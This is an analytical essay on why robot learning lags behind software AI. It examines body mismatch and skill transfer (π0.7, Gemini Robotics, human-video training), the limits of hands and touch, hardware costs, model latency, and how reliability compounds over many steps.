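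Robots take commands in different formats. Some take an angle for every joint, while others take a position for the hand and use software to work out the angles. *CLIFT* (2026), which adapts a Google policy to the Unitree G1 humanoid, mixes formats on a single robot. The policy sends joint angles for the arms and hands, but only a velocity and a turning angle for the lower body. A separate controller turns these outputs into joint commands and keeps the robot balanced.

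Putting every robot's commands in one format doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories and reduced each command to seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper's opening. They did not align the robots' coordinate systems, and a number could stand for an absolute position, a change in position or a speed, depending on the robot. The same seven numbers could therefore make two robots move very differently.

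### What a video of shirt folding leaves out

Suppose a robot with two-finger grippers has to learn from a video of a person folding a shirt. The video shows how the cloth moves, which part goes over which, the order of the folds and what the finished shirt looks like. It also shows roughly where the person grips the cloth and the path of each hand.

The video does not show how hard the fingers pinch or how firmly a palm presses the cloth flat. It contains no joint commands, and the person's shoulder and elbow don't correspond to the robot's joints. The robot may also be unable to copy the person's grasp. A person can slide four fingers under a hem and smooth the fabric with the other hand, but the robot's gripper has to pinch an edge.

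A grasp that works on one robot may not suit another, even if their grippers are similar. On the small two-armed robot that supplied most of Physical Intelligence's folding data, operators often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. Ai and colleagues found that a straight-down grasp suits the larger UR5e better, so it would be using the wrong technique if it copied the recorded motion exactly.

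### Missing knowledge or unusable knowledge

A mismatch between bodies is a form of data scarcity if data means only recordings that a particular robot can learn from. If any record of the task counts, data on shirt folding is plentiful, because people have filmed it many times, and mismatch becomes a rival to scarcity as the explanation for slow progress. The robot then lacks a way to turn those films into its own movements, which only weakly supports the claim that knowledge is missing.

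A defender of the knowledge-bottleneck hypothesis can rightly reply that forces and joint commands are knowledge too. But much of that knowledge concerns the robot's body rather than the task, so a robot might learn it once and use it for many tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers want 20 kinds of robot to do 1,000 tasks. They would need 20,000 sets of recordings if every kind of robot needed its own set for every task, but about 1,020 might be enough if a policy could learn about tasks and bodies separately.

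Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how well skills transfer from one body to another. The first large test used Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. O'Neill and colleagues trained Google's RT-1 and RT-2 on data from nine kinds of robot arm, and called the resulting models RT-X. Although they added no mechanism to bridge the differences between bodies, RT-X improved on policies trained only on data from the robot and setting used in the test. However, those robots already had recordings of their own, and most of the skills in the collection involved picking things up and putting them down. The experiment showed that other robots' data could supplement a robot's own data, but not that they could replace it.

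### From human hands to robot grippers

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, treated people as another kind of robot. People wore a head camera, and in some recordings a camera on each wrist, while they repeated household tasks. Software reconstructed the movement of the head and the positions of 17 points on each hand. The researchers used the palm, middle finger and ring finger to calculate a position and orientation that could stand in for those of a robot's gripper.

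They left out joint angles, which are hard to approximate for a person. They also left out the opening and closing of the hand, because it is hard to estimate with software how open a hand is while it holds something. So the robot had to learn when to grip from robot recordings alone.

The researchers then trained π0.5, Physical Intelligence's policy for household chores, on an equal mix of human recordings and related robot recordings. Each of four tests included something the robot had to do that only the human recordings covered. The researchers used three hours of human recordings for each of the first three tests and five hours for the fourth, which involved eggs.

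| Test | In the robot recordings | Only in the human recordings | Score with robot data only | Score with human data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | Spice racks in other homes | The home used for the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | Dressers in other homes | The home used for the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Rubbish and dinnerware | New objects such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
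| Packing eggs | Putting eggs into cartons | Sorting the eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two scores are success rates, and the other two depend on how many objects the robot put in the right place. Without the human recordings, the robot could pack eggs but distributed them between the cartons more or less at random.

In all four tests, the robot could already make the basic movements, and the human recordings supplied a new room, new objects or a new rule. Still, the recordings helped with movement as well as planning. In the two tidying tests, π0.5 first chose the next step in words and then produced the movements for it. When the researchers used human data only to train the choice of steps, the robot misapplied some instructions, such as by picking up spice bottles that were already on the tray. It did best when they trained both stages on the human recordings.

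Kareer and colleagues also varied the diversity of the robot data used in pretraining while keeping the training method the same. The human recordings gave no benefit with no robot pretraining or with a quarter of the full variety. They helped substantially at three-quarters and above, and helped more when the researchers included data from other kinds of robot. In the dresser test, the human recordings didn't help at half the full variety or less, and may have done harm.

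This complicates the idea that the knowledge was already there in an unusable format. The human recordings contained useful knowledge, but the policy could use it only after training on varied robot data. The ability to learn from another body came at least partly from more data rather than a better algorithm. But people can imitate someone with a different body without first practising in many bodies, so a better learner might need much less preparation.

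Human recordings were nearly as useful as the robot's own for the eggs and the dresser, but not for clearing the table, where the robot scored 65% with its own recordings and 25% with human recordings alone. The researchers also tried 400 demonstrations (about seven and a half hours) of the same task from a different robot, a UR5 arm. These too improved on the baseline but fell short of the robot's own data, even though the UR5 has a gripper and motors.

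These recordings were also much easier to learn from than ordinary video, because the people repeated each task as robot operators do and kept their hands in view of the camera. The results therefore don't show how much a robot could learn from YouTube, where hands are often out of sight and the camera may be across the room. *PhysBrain* (2025) is more cautious about first-person video, arguing that robots can't use it directly because their bodies differ from human bodies. It turns the videos into structured training examples about the scene and the activity, then uses those to prepare a vision-language model for robot training.

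### Folding shirts on a different robot

In the most impressive transfer between robots, Ai and colleagues had the π0.7 policy fold T-shirts on Physical Intelligence's two-armed UR5e without further training, and it succeeded 80% of the time. The company had collected most of its folding data on lightweight two-armed robots and none on the UR5e, whose arms are longer and much heavier, and stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge.

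For comparison, the company recruited ten of its most experienced teleoperators, who averaged about 375 hours of practice across all its robots. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e before. Each made three attempts without warming up, with the same starting shirt position and time limit as the policy. The company reports that they succeeded 80.6% of the time. No whole number of successes in 30 attempts gives that figure, so the count or the averaging must have differed slightly from the description. The operators also completed a little more of the task on average, 90.9% against the policy's 85.6%.

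The policy therefore matched experts' first attempts with an awkward machine, and the experts would presumably have improved with practice. The samples are also small. If the robot also made 30 attempts, its 80% success rate would be compatible with a true rate of about 63% to 90%.

The operators' performance shows that the UR5e is physically able to fold shirts, and that a person can transfer the skill to it without any recordings of that robot doing the task. The operators had spent their lives handling cloth and hundreds of hours controlling robots, and for learners with that background, the mismatch was a modest obstacle.

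The two robots also had a lot in common, including grippers with two parallel fingers, a front camera and a camera on each wrist. Physical Intelligence had already trained the policy on data from the UR5e doing other tasks, such as putting a pouch into a backpack, so only the combination of this robot with laundry folding was new.

π0.7 did adapt its technique. It used the straight-down grasp on the UR5e, although operators of the source robot often tilted the gripper. In another test, it had to put shirts into a grocery bag with a single UR5e arm. The recordings came from a smaller robot that held the bag open with one arm and inserted the shirt with the other, but π0.7 used the longer reach of the UR5e to do the job with one arm.

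A second model helped with the folding by generating images of how the scene should look a few seconds later. It was trained on large collections of images and video, so it could depict a plausible grasp and shirt position for the UR5e, and these images significantly improved the results. Images and video from other sources could therefore make up for some of the apparent shortage of robot data.

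Earlier policies from the same company had more trouble as the bodies grew less alike. All of them could set a table with a robot that hadn't supplied any of the data when several other kinds of robot had. When all the data came from the UR5e and the test robot was smaller, π0.5 did very poorly while π0.6 still did well. On the grocery-bag task, π0.7 was clearly better than both. The developers changed both the data and the training method between versions, so these comparisons don't show which change improved transfer. They also tested whether the command format was to blame, but switching the earlier policies from joint angles to hand positions made no noticeable difference.

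Physical Intelligence ran all these tests itself. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that because the training set is so large and varied, it is hard to establish what the policy was not trained on. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* gives an example from outside the folding tests, in which a supposedly new air-fryer task closely resembled a recording in the training data.

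### Adapting Gemini Robotics to new bodies

Google DeepMind has pursued the same goal with its Gemini Robotics models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a policy that controls both the Apollo 2 humanoid and the Franka Duo, a robot with two arms and simple grippers. According to the website gmagazine, a single trained network runs three bodies, but two of them are the same humanoid with different hands. One network can also control several robots without transferring any skill between them, if it learned to control each robot from that robot's own recordings.

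According to company figures reported in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the Franka Duo succeeded 74.2% of the time at general picking and placing. Apollo, with five-fingered SharpaWave hands, succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb, 36% at screwing one in, and 44% at tying a trash bag. The tasks differ too much for these figures to measure the effect of a mismatch between bodies.

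The smaller On-Device model is a better test, because Google tried it on robots it wasn't originally trained on. Google DeepMind (2025) trained the first version only for ALOHA robots, then adapted it to a two-armed Franka and to Apollo. Parada writes that the second version can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot's shape and sensors are very different.

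Google DeepMind's official description of the model, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), gives results for two such robots with the smallest and largest amounts of new data.

| Robot | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 0% to 6.7% | 6.7% to 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% to 33.3% | 24.4% to 75.6% |

With the largest amount of new data, the second version succeeded eight times as often as the first on the SO101 and more than twice as often on the Dexmate. A better starting model can therefore learn much more from the same few hours of data, though the improvement may come from more pretraining data, a better method or both. All the SO101 percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each may be based on as few as 15 attempts.

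A model can adapt to a robot in this way without doing all the robot's tasks well. At its best, the SO101 still failed almost half the time. Google also measured the new data in hours per task, which suggests that the robot needed examples of each task and not just general data about its body. If so, the amount of new data needed would grow with every task. The company says the model has known limitations with robots that have many joints and with tasks unlike those in training. Only testers Google has selected can use the model, and the published results are Google's own.

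### Where transfer still needs new work

Parada also writes that moving learned skills between robot bodies "remains incredibly difficult". One reason is that a controller learns to correct for the quirks of one robot's motors, and those corrections can be wrong on another robot. *TRACE* (2026) transferred a whole-body controller from the Unitree G1 to the H2, a larger humanoid. To address this problem, the researchers first adjusted the scale of the commands and matched the way the joints responded to them. They then trained the controller further on the H2, which succeeded 65% to 80% of the time at picking up a pillow, opening a door and opening a trash can.

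*GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (2026) moved a similar controller from the G1 to a humanoid called the Maker L01. The researchers recalculated their whole collection of movements to fit the new body, a process called retargeting, then trained the controller further. The robot could follow a person's movements and handle household objects under live human command, but the researchers showed only examples and gave no success rates. Retargeting can sometimes convert existing movement data for a new body, but it works best for the path of the limbs and doesn't determine how hard a hand should squeeze.

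### How much of the lag mismatch can explain

Differences between robots' bodies probably explain only a modest part of the lag today. π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time at tasks in its training data, and between 60% and 80% of the time at new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. This gap of roughly 10 to 30 percentage points includes the effect of new tasks, so the effect of a different body may be smaller. The results apply only to robots with similar grippers and cameras, and the gap could be much larger for a hand with 22 joints.

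AgiBot's tests suggest the same. The G2-90D, which supplied very little of the training data, succeeded less often than the G1-OP. But even if mismatch caused that whole difference, the G2-90D would still fail more than half the time without it. Physical Intelligence's policies for turning keys and similar challenges also failed about half the time, even though they were trained on recordings of those exact tasks on the same robots.

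Mismatch could matter much more once human video is counted. The comparisons between robots measure only the loss within robot datasets, which are tiny next to the video on YouTube. If policies learned to use a large part of that video, robots might improve by far more than 10 to 30 points, which would mean that mismatch had been a major cause of the lag. Kareer and colleagues give some reason to expect progress, but they used only 14 hours of carefully recorded demonstrations.

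If transfer keeps improving, the mismatch between bodies will explain less and less of any remaining lag, first for two-armed robots with grippers and later, perhaps, for humanoid hands. If robots could learn from one another's recordings and from human video but still couldn't cook a meal, the failure would need a different explanation. They might lack information about force and touch, which neither joint commands nor video record well, or their hands might be too weak and clumsy to use what the policy has learned.

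## Hardware cost, hands and touch

Hardware could hold robots back in several ways. Robots may cost so much that few people can train one. Their hands may be too weak or clumsy for the work, or unable to feel what they touch. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, though people often treat them as one. A high price can slow research, but it can't explain why a robot that a laboratory already owns fails to turn a key. A hand can also be strong and have as many joints as a person's but have no sense of touch.

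### The teleoperation test

One way to find out whether a robot's body is to blame is to let a person control it. The reasoning runs as follows.

1. A person completes a task by teleoperating the robot.
2. The robot's own policy fails at the same task.
3. The person and the policy use the same hands, motors and sensors.
4. The body is therefore capable of the task, and the failure must come from the policy.

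Karol Hausman, who co-founded Physical Intelligence, makes this argument in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Training General Robots for Any Task*. He recalls that more than a decade ago robots could clean an entire house "if teleoperated", and concludes that intelligence has always been the bottleneck in robotics. He also thinks that robots with simple grippers could have chopped vegetables or cooked long ago if anyone had known how to control them. He gives no success rates for these examples, and he has an interest in the conclusion because his company builds policies rather than robots.

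Policies that learn from demonstrations provide stronger evidence, because an operator has to succeed at a task to record a good demonstration. Physical Intelligence's policies failed about half the time at turning a key and similar challenges. The robots' hands did not make those tasks impossible, since operators had used the same hands to record the demonstrations.

Cheap robots can pass the test too. In ALOHA, a low-cost teleoperation system, an operator moves one pair of arms and a second pair copies the motion. Each policy trained on these recordings learns a task that people have already done with inexpensive arms and two-fingered grippers, which suggests that some useful manipulation doesn't need costly precision machinery.

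The operator and the policy often don't have equal equipment, though. An operator who stands beside the robot sees the scene in depth and can lean over for a better view, while the policy gets images from a few cameras. If the policy then fails, better cameras might be enough to fix it. A fair test would show the operator only what the robot's cameras record.

### Tasks that defeat operators

Developers choose tasks that suit their robots. Nobody records hundreds of demonstrations of a task that operators can't do, so a long list of teleoperated successes doesn't show that a robot's hands could manage most housework. A better measure would compare operators' performance with that of people using their own hands on the same tasks.

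*HRDexDB* (2026), a collection of 3,215 recorded grasps, comes close to such a comparison. People succeeded in all 541 grasps they made with their own hands. The other 2,674 attempts used four kinds of robot hand, and some of these attempts failed. Two of the robot hands, both made by Inspire, have thumbs that move too little for certain pinches, which even experienced operators struggled to reproduce. However, the operators were trying to copy particular human grasps, and might have done better picking up each object in whatever way suited the robot.

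Other hands give operators less trouble. *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026) describes a hand with partly soft fingers. An operator used it to try ten kinds of grasp, 20 times each, and an attempt counted as a success if the object stayed in place when the hand then turned 90 degrees. The operator could see the hand but felt nothing through it, and still succeeded at least 80% of the time with every grasp. A dollar bill was among the easier objects. But most manual work requires more than holding an object still, and the test did not include using a tool or moving an object within the fingers.

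The design of a robot's hand can make a large difference to how well it grasps. *PACT* (2026) tested three robot hands on the same ten everyday objects, including a mug, a mustard bottle and a power drill, and used the same strategy for each object with all three hands. A hand designed around its fingertips alone succeeded only 32% of the time. It failed because it made poor contact with the objects, not because they were too heavy. Its median attempt lasted the full 60 seconds allowed, compared with 8.1 and 12.8 seconds for the other two hands. Even those two were slow, since a person needs only a second or two to pick up a mug.

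Software can matter as much as the hand. *Concurrent Prehensile and Nonprehensile Manipulation* (2026) tested one training method on two robot hands, the Allegro and the LEAP, with the same amount of demonstration data for each. The Allegro did better at a task that combined grasping and pulling, partly because it was steadier with small, thin objects, and the paper concludes that hardware can limit a robot's best performance. But in one comparison of methods on the same hand, the paper's method succeeded in 20 of 34 attempts, while the strongest rival learning method succeeded in 2.

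Hausman accepts that better hands would let robots do more, but argues that policies can't yet do what a person can by teleoperating the simple hands robots already have. This is true of keys and locks, but it may not stay true for every task. When π0.7 folded shirts on an unfamiliar robot, it did about as well as experienced operators on their first attempts. Once a policy matches the best operators at a task, teleoperation can no longer show that the robot's body is capable of more, and the hands may become the main limit.

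If an operator can do a task by controlling the robot, the robot's body is capable of that task. A failure is harder to interpret, because the hand may be incapable of the task or the controls may be too crude for the operator to use all the hand's fingers.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data, and that more of it won't make their robots dexterous.

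He begins with speech recognition, image labelling and language models, the great successes of learning from examples. In each case, he says, engineers first put the raw signal into a form that suited the learning system. Speech software usually cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits them into frequency bands. Much of this processing came from telephone engineers, who had worked out how much of a voice a listener needs to understand it. Image networks treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in a picture, an idea that came from studies of the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models receive tokens, each represented by a long list of numbers that reflects how people use it.

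Engineers could do this because people had already invented ways to record and send sound, pictures and words. But nobody can record what a hand feels and replay it to another person, so engineers don't know which parts of the sensation a learner would need.

Brooks then describes how much people depend on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. They come in four types that differ in how quickly they adapt and how large an area they cover. Together they detect gentle pressure, stretching skin and the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Separate sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force. In all, biologists have found fifteen families of neurons involved in touch.

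Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden, filmed a woman lighting a match before and after an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips. At first, she took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With numb fingertips, she repeatedly failed to pick up a match, could not lift one that had fallen on the table, and fumbled to turn the match the right way round. She eventually lit one, but took about four times as long.

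Humanoid companies record almost no information about touch. According to Brooks, Figure planned to teach its robots from first-person video of people, and Tesla had workers wear sets of five cameras while they did chores. Teleoperation adds little about touch, because the operator receives at most crude feedback. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who set the challenges with keys and other household objects, as saying that operators have no good way to feel forces at the robot's wrists and can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them. Holson also guesses from videos that the robots are precise only to within 1 to 3 centimetres.

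Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing. A standard policy turns current sensor readings into the next movement. People seem to follow a plan, such as loosening a lid before lifting it, and use touch to adjust each step. He thinks robots would have to learn both the plan and how touch should change it. He expected it to take more than ten years for anyone to profitably deploy humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

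Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has to persuade investors who ask why it doesn't build humanoids, so he has a stake in the question too. His historical argument is weaker than his evidence about hands, because three successes with carefully prepared data don't prove that learning fails without such preparation. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, which suggests that fingertip sensation made her faster and surer but wasn't necessary. But she could still feel with the rest of her hand, and she had surely lit matches before.

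If Brooks is right, robots lack touch data because their current hands can't record it, and no learning algorithm can train on data that was never recorded. This would slow robotics down whether knowledge or the algorithm is the main limit on general capability, so slow progress in robotics would be little evidence for either. His complaint about plans, however, suggests a fault in the learning method that touch sensors alone wouldn't fix.

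### Skills learned without touch

Some skills don't need a sense of touch. Holson himself says so about folding towels and T-shirts, in a passage that Brooks quotes. The robot can pinch the cloth, see whether the grasp worked and be a centimetre or two off without spoiling the result.

Policies that rely on cameras now handle more than cloth. Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence, who joined Hausman in the Sequoia Capital interview, says the company's models take in images and text and produce text and actions. Parada says Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 uses vision and language to control motors, and the company reports that the model succeeded at precise insertion nearly 90% of the time with a two-fingered gripper. People rely heavily on touch when fitting one part into another. A robot may also get some indirect information about contact from its joints, for example when a gripper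 stops closing before it should.

Teleoperation can look like an even better reply to Brooks, but it doesn't show that a learner could find out how objects behave in the hand without ever having felt anything. Operators manage many tasks without feeling what the robot touches, but they have spent their lives touching things. They know how a wet plate slides and how firmly to hold an egg, so they can often judge from sight alone what the robot's hand would feel. Their success shows only that a person who already has this knowledge can do without touch for a while.

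A policy can learn some of a human operator's skill with touch from teleoperation. If the operator closes the gripper gently around an egg, the recording includes that gentle command, and the policy can copy it without touch data. Ordinary video contains no such commands, so Brooks's objection applies more strongly to learning from videos of people than to learning from teleoperated robots.

Researchers have also begun to collect data about touch. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that holds a robot hand parallel to a person's own hand, about 10 centimetres away. The robot's fingers move when the person's do, and touch sensors on the robot hand record the contact. The person feels some of the force through the joints. Brooks calls this a step beyond visual data, though still far from the full human sense of touch.

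*PanTact* (2026) describes a wearable contact interface used to teach a humanoid to pick up a small object and then hold a bulky one between its arms. The researchers collected 100 demonstrations and tested two versions of their method 20 times each, with success rates of 85% and 80%. A comparison method that tracked only hand position consistently failed to support the bulky object, but that method also left arm posture unspecified, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of contact data. The results do show that a robot can learn a skill involving contact from a modest number of demonstrations, though the contact was along the arms, and fingertip contact is a harder problem.

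### Grippers and five-fingered hands

Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2 with several kinds of hand. Humanoid Guide gives the success rates from the company's charts. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* repeats three of those rates for the SharpaWave hand, taking them from reports by Bloomberg and The Chosun Daily.

| Robot and hand | Task | Success rate |
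|---|---|---|
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | Putting together sets of tools | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | General picking and placing | 74.2% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered SharpaWave hand | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered SharpaWave hand | Tying a trash bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered SharpaWave hand | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
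| Apollo 2, five-fingered SharpaWave hand | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered SharpaWave hand | Using a dustpan | 32% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hand | Picking up objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hand | Picking up objects from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hand | Picking up objects from the floor | 45.7% |

Apart from unscrewing the bulb, the SharpaWave hand succeeded 32% to 44% of the time and the gripper 74% to 90%. Five fingers may well be harder to control than two, but these results don't establish that, because the tasks and the rest of the robots' bodies also differed. For example, the SharpaWave hand had to tie a bag, while the gripper had to assemble a set of tools. To isolate the effect of the hand, Google DeepMind would have to test both hands on the same tasks, on the same arms, with similar amounts of training data.

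Comparisons within one kind of hand are more informative. The SharpaWave hand unscrewed a bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. All five of its results are multiples of 4%, so each may come from just 25 attempts. If so, the true rate for screwing in could be from about 20% to 55%, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap between the two tasks. The fingers can evidently grip a bulb and turn it. Screwing it in also requires lining up the threads, which is hard to see but easy to feel, so touch might help. A policy with more practice might also learn to do it by sight. Similarly, Apollo's success rate with the Inspire hand was about 30 percentage points lower at the floor, where a humanoid has to crouch, than at the shelf.

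A newer version of the software had success rates 30% to 100% higher than the previous version in Google's laboratory tests, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. If the increase applied equally to every task, success with the ziplock bag would rise from 40% to between 52% and 80%. Google has also shown Apollo tying a bow with five-fingered hands. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, claims "human-level dexterity" for hands with 22 independent movements, the same number as the SharpaWave hand, but gives no figures to support it. If the hands were the same for both versions, the gains came from better software, and the hands had not been the main limit.

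Apollo robots using the new model also assembled car parts at several Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate, according to Google. This challenges Brooks's ten-year forecast, though he was predicting profitable use, and a high success rate doesn't show that a robot earns more than it costs.

### What robots cost

Robot prices matter mainly because every operator needs a robot to record data. A mobile ALOHA kit costs a little over $30,000. If it lasts three years and runs for 2,000 hours a year, it adds about $5 to the cost of each hour of data. When a single research arm cost as much as the whole kit does today, four arms would have added $20 an hour. If the operator is paid $20 an hour, cheaper arms would have cut the total cost of equipment and wages from $40 to $25 an hour, but even a free robot would now reduce it only to $20. This estimate is rough because the lifetime and wage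 are guesses and it leaves out repairs, rent and failed recordings.

Humanoids cost more. Apptronik, the maker of Apollo, is aiming for a hardware price below $50,000, according to Sacra's *Apptronik Apollo targets repetitive warehousing*. On the same assumptions, hardware at that price would cost about $8 per hour of data. Jointed fingers could raise that figure, since Brooks writes that nobody has made them strong and durable enough for real industrial use. A US ban on Chinese-made robots could also raise it. The Next Web reports that the United States has moved to ban future sales, and many of the machines that could run Google's software come from China.

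Collecting the 270,000 hours of data behind GEN-0 would take 45 kits at ALOHA's price, or $1.35 million of equipment, plus $5.4 million in wages. That is far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars, and perhaps billions, that Brooks says investors and technology companies have put into training humanoids. High prices are probably much of the reason robot data were scarce when these companies started, but a well-funded company can now afford to collect a great deal. People can also record data with hand-held grippers and need a robot only to test the result.

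Hausman expects the cost of data to become "basically negative" once robots do paid work, because customers will pay for the hours that the robots record. Robots must first be good enough to hire, so this helps most with tasks they already do well.

### Response time and the size of the model

A chatbot can spend a minute on an answer, but robots need to respond quickly, which makes it harder to use very large models. A glass that slips from a robot's hand at table height, for example, hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds.

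A larger network is slower because the computer has to read its parameters from memory every time it runs. For a typical network that uses all its parameters each time, the shortest possible time is

time per run = (number of parameters × bytes per parameter) ÷ memory speed

Springenberg says that Physical Intelligence's models have up to about 7 billion parameters, which take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. If the robot's onboard computer reads 250 gigabytes a second, a speed chosen for illustration, each run of the model would take at least 0.056 seconds. A model ten times as large would take at least 0.56 seconds, and a falling glass would have landed by then. The larger model would also need 140 gigabytes of memory, and the robot would have to carry and power the hardware.

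Developers partly avoid the problem by having the policy produce a second or two of movement at a time. The robot can then keep moving while the network computes the next movements, but until those are ready, the robot is acting on old images. This does little harm when the robot is folding a shirt, but much more when an object slips.

They can also run a larger model on a distant server. Gemini Robotics 2.5 does this, according to UA.News, so its commands take longer to arrive. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 runs on the robot without a connection. Google DeepMind describes it as competitive with larger models on familiar tasks. Its weakness on unfamiliar tasks suggests that small models may lose the most in generality, which is the ability in dispute here. But the company does not say whether size is the reason, and the training data could be responsible instead.

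Another option is to divide the work between a model that plans and a faster one that moves the robot. Google's planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, also has to notice when a step is finished, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model identified such moments with 91.3% accuracy and was off by 0.96 seconds on average. An error of that length could overfill a cup. Much larger models were similarly accurate, but ER 2 ran four times as fast.

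Slow responses limit today's robots. The Next Web notes that robots running Gemini Robotics 2 pause before movements that people make without thinking. But robots also often fail at tasks that don't require quick responses, such as handling a trash bag or a lock.

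## Safety limits and the reliability that physical work demands

A robot can safely retry some tasks, such as opening a lock, but if it spills hot oil it may burn somebody. This danger limits how much robots can practise, which slows their learning. It also raises the standard a robot must meet before anyone will let it work among people, so a robot can seem to lack an ability it already has.

Robots that learn by trial and error make mistakes, which are more dangerous in some tasks than in others. In Patel's interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded Physical Intelligence, contrasts washing dishes with driving. Most people would let a child wash dishes without constant supervision, even though a plate might break, but nobody would put a five-year-old in charge of a car. When practice is dangerous, a robot has to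 learn from demonstrations, supervised attempts or simulation. Danger is therefore one cause of the data shortage, though a robot that needed fewer mistakes to learn would be less affected.

A high safety standard can keep a robot out of use even after it has learned most of a skill. If a robot could carry a pan of hot oil across a kitchen 99 times out of 100, no restaurant would use it, and anyone who judged robotics by the machines working in restaurants would conclude that robots can't carry pans. The standard also slows learning, because robots that aren't allowed to work can't collect data on the job.

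### How small error rates add up

Most physical jobs have many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent and never corrected, the chance of completing n steps is

chance of success = p^n

With 50 steps that are each 99% reliable, this gives 0.99^50, or about 61%.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |
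| 99.99% | 99.5% |

To finish the whole job 99% of the time, the robot would need to be about 99.98% reliable at each step. A robot that does each step well could therefore still fail to finish often enough to look incompetent.

Real failures are rarely independent. Suppose a robot never fails in half of all kitchens and is 98% reliable per step in the other half, perhaps because the lighting is poor. Its average reliability is still 99% per step, but it would finish 68% of its 50-step jobs, instead of the 61% expected if failures were independent, because its failures are concentrated in half the kitchens.

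Correcting errors makes a much bigger difference. If the robot notices and repairs a share r of its failures, the formula becomes

chance of success = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^n

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a robot has a 61% chance of completing 50 steps. Repairing half of the failures raises that chance to 78%. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 95%, the same as making every step ten times less likely to fail.

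A robot can repair a mistake only if it notices it and can undo it. A dropped glass stays broken, and Rivière and Denain point out that many cooking errors can't be fixed because of timing. Noticing errors may be getting easier. Anthropic tested its language models as supervisors of VLAs and found that newer models were better at recognising when a proposed movement would fail. The supervised VLAs still did slightly worse than VLAs working alone, except on tasks that the VLA could not do by itself.

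Dyna Robotics has shown that learning to recover from mistakes can make a robot more reliable at a single task. Allinson (2025), in *Dyna Robotics unveils ‘breakthrough in robust, real-world embodied AI’*, reports that the company's DYNA-1 model controlled a pair of fixed arms for 24 hours and folded more than 700 napkins to restaurant standards, with a success rate above 99.4%. It worked without human help, at 60% of human speed. Dyna's earlier models usually became unstable after an hour or two and needed a person to correct them. The company then added a reward model, which scores how well the robot is doing. This let the robot explore different movements and learn to recover from mistakes such as picking up several napkins at once.

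If every failed fold had stopped the robot, a success rate of 99.4% would have given it only about a 1.5% chance of folding 700 napkins without stopping. Dyna ran this test itself, on one kind of object, but the test shows that a robot can learn by trial and error in the real world when its mistakes are harmless.

A chatbot's user can recover from its mistakes. Someone who gets a bad paragraph can delete it and ask again, and a programmer can restore an old version of a file. Stanford HAI reports that software agents fail in about one attempt in three, yet they are still useful. A robot that broke something in a third of its attempts would be useless in most homes. People may therefore judge software capable and a robot incapable at the same failure rate, which would make robotics' lag look larger than it is.

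Software doesn't always have this advantage. An agent may be unable to reverse a payment, for example. Levine also told Patel that a person might never learn that an AI assistant's answer was wrong, whereas a badly folded T-shirt is obvious.

### Why driverless cars took so long

Driverless cars are a difficult case for the view that more data would soon solve robotics. Their developers had large fleets, plenty of data and heavy investment. In Smart Industry's *Robotics isn’t having its ChatGPT moment just yet*, the technology investor Sandesh Patnam recalls that it once seemed a model would learn to drive if it covered enough miles and scenarios. Google started its project in 2009, and Patel remembers seeing demonstrations as a teenager in which a car drove to Taco Bell. But Waymo (2023), the company that grew out of the project, did not report on its first million miles with no human driver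 until 2023.

Waymo's service has since grown from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, when it reached 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026.

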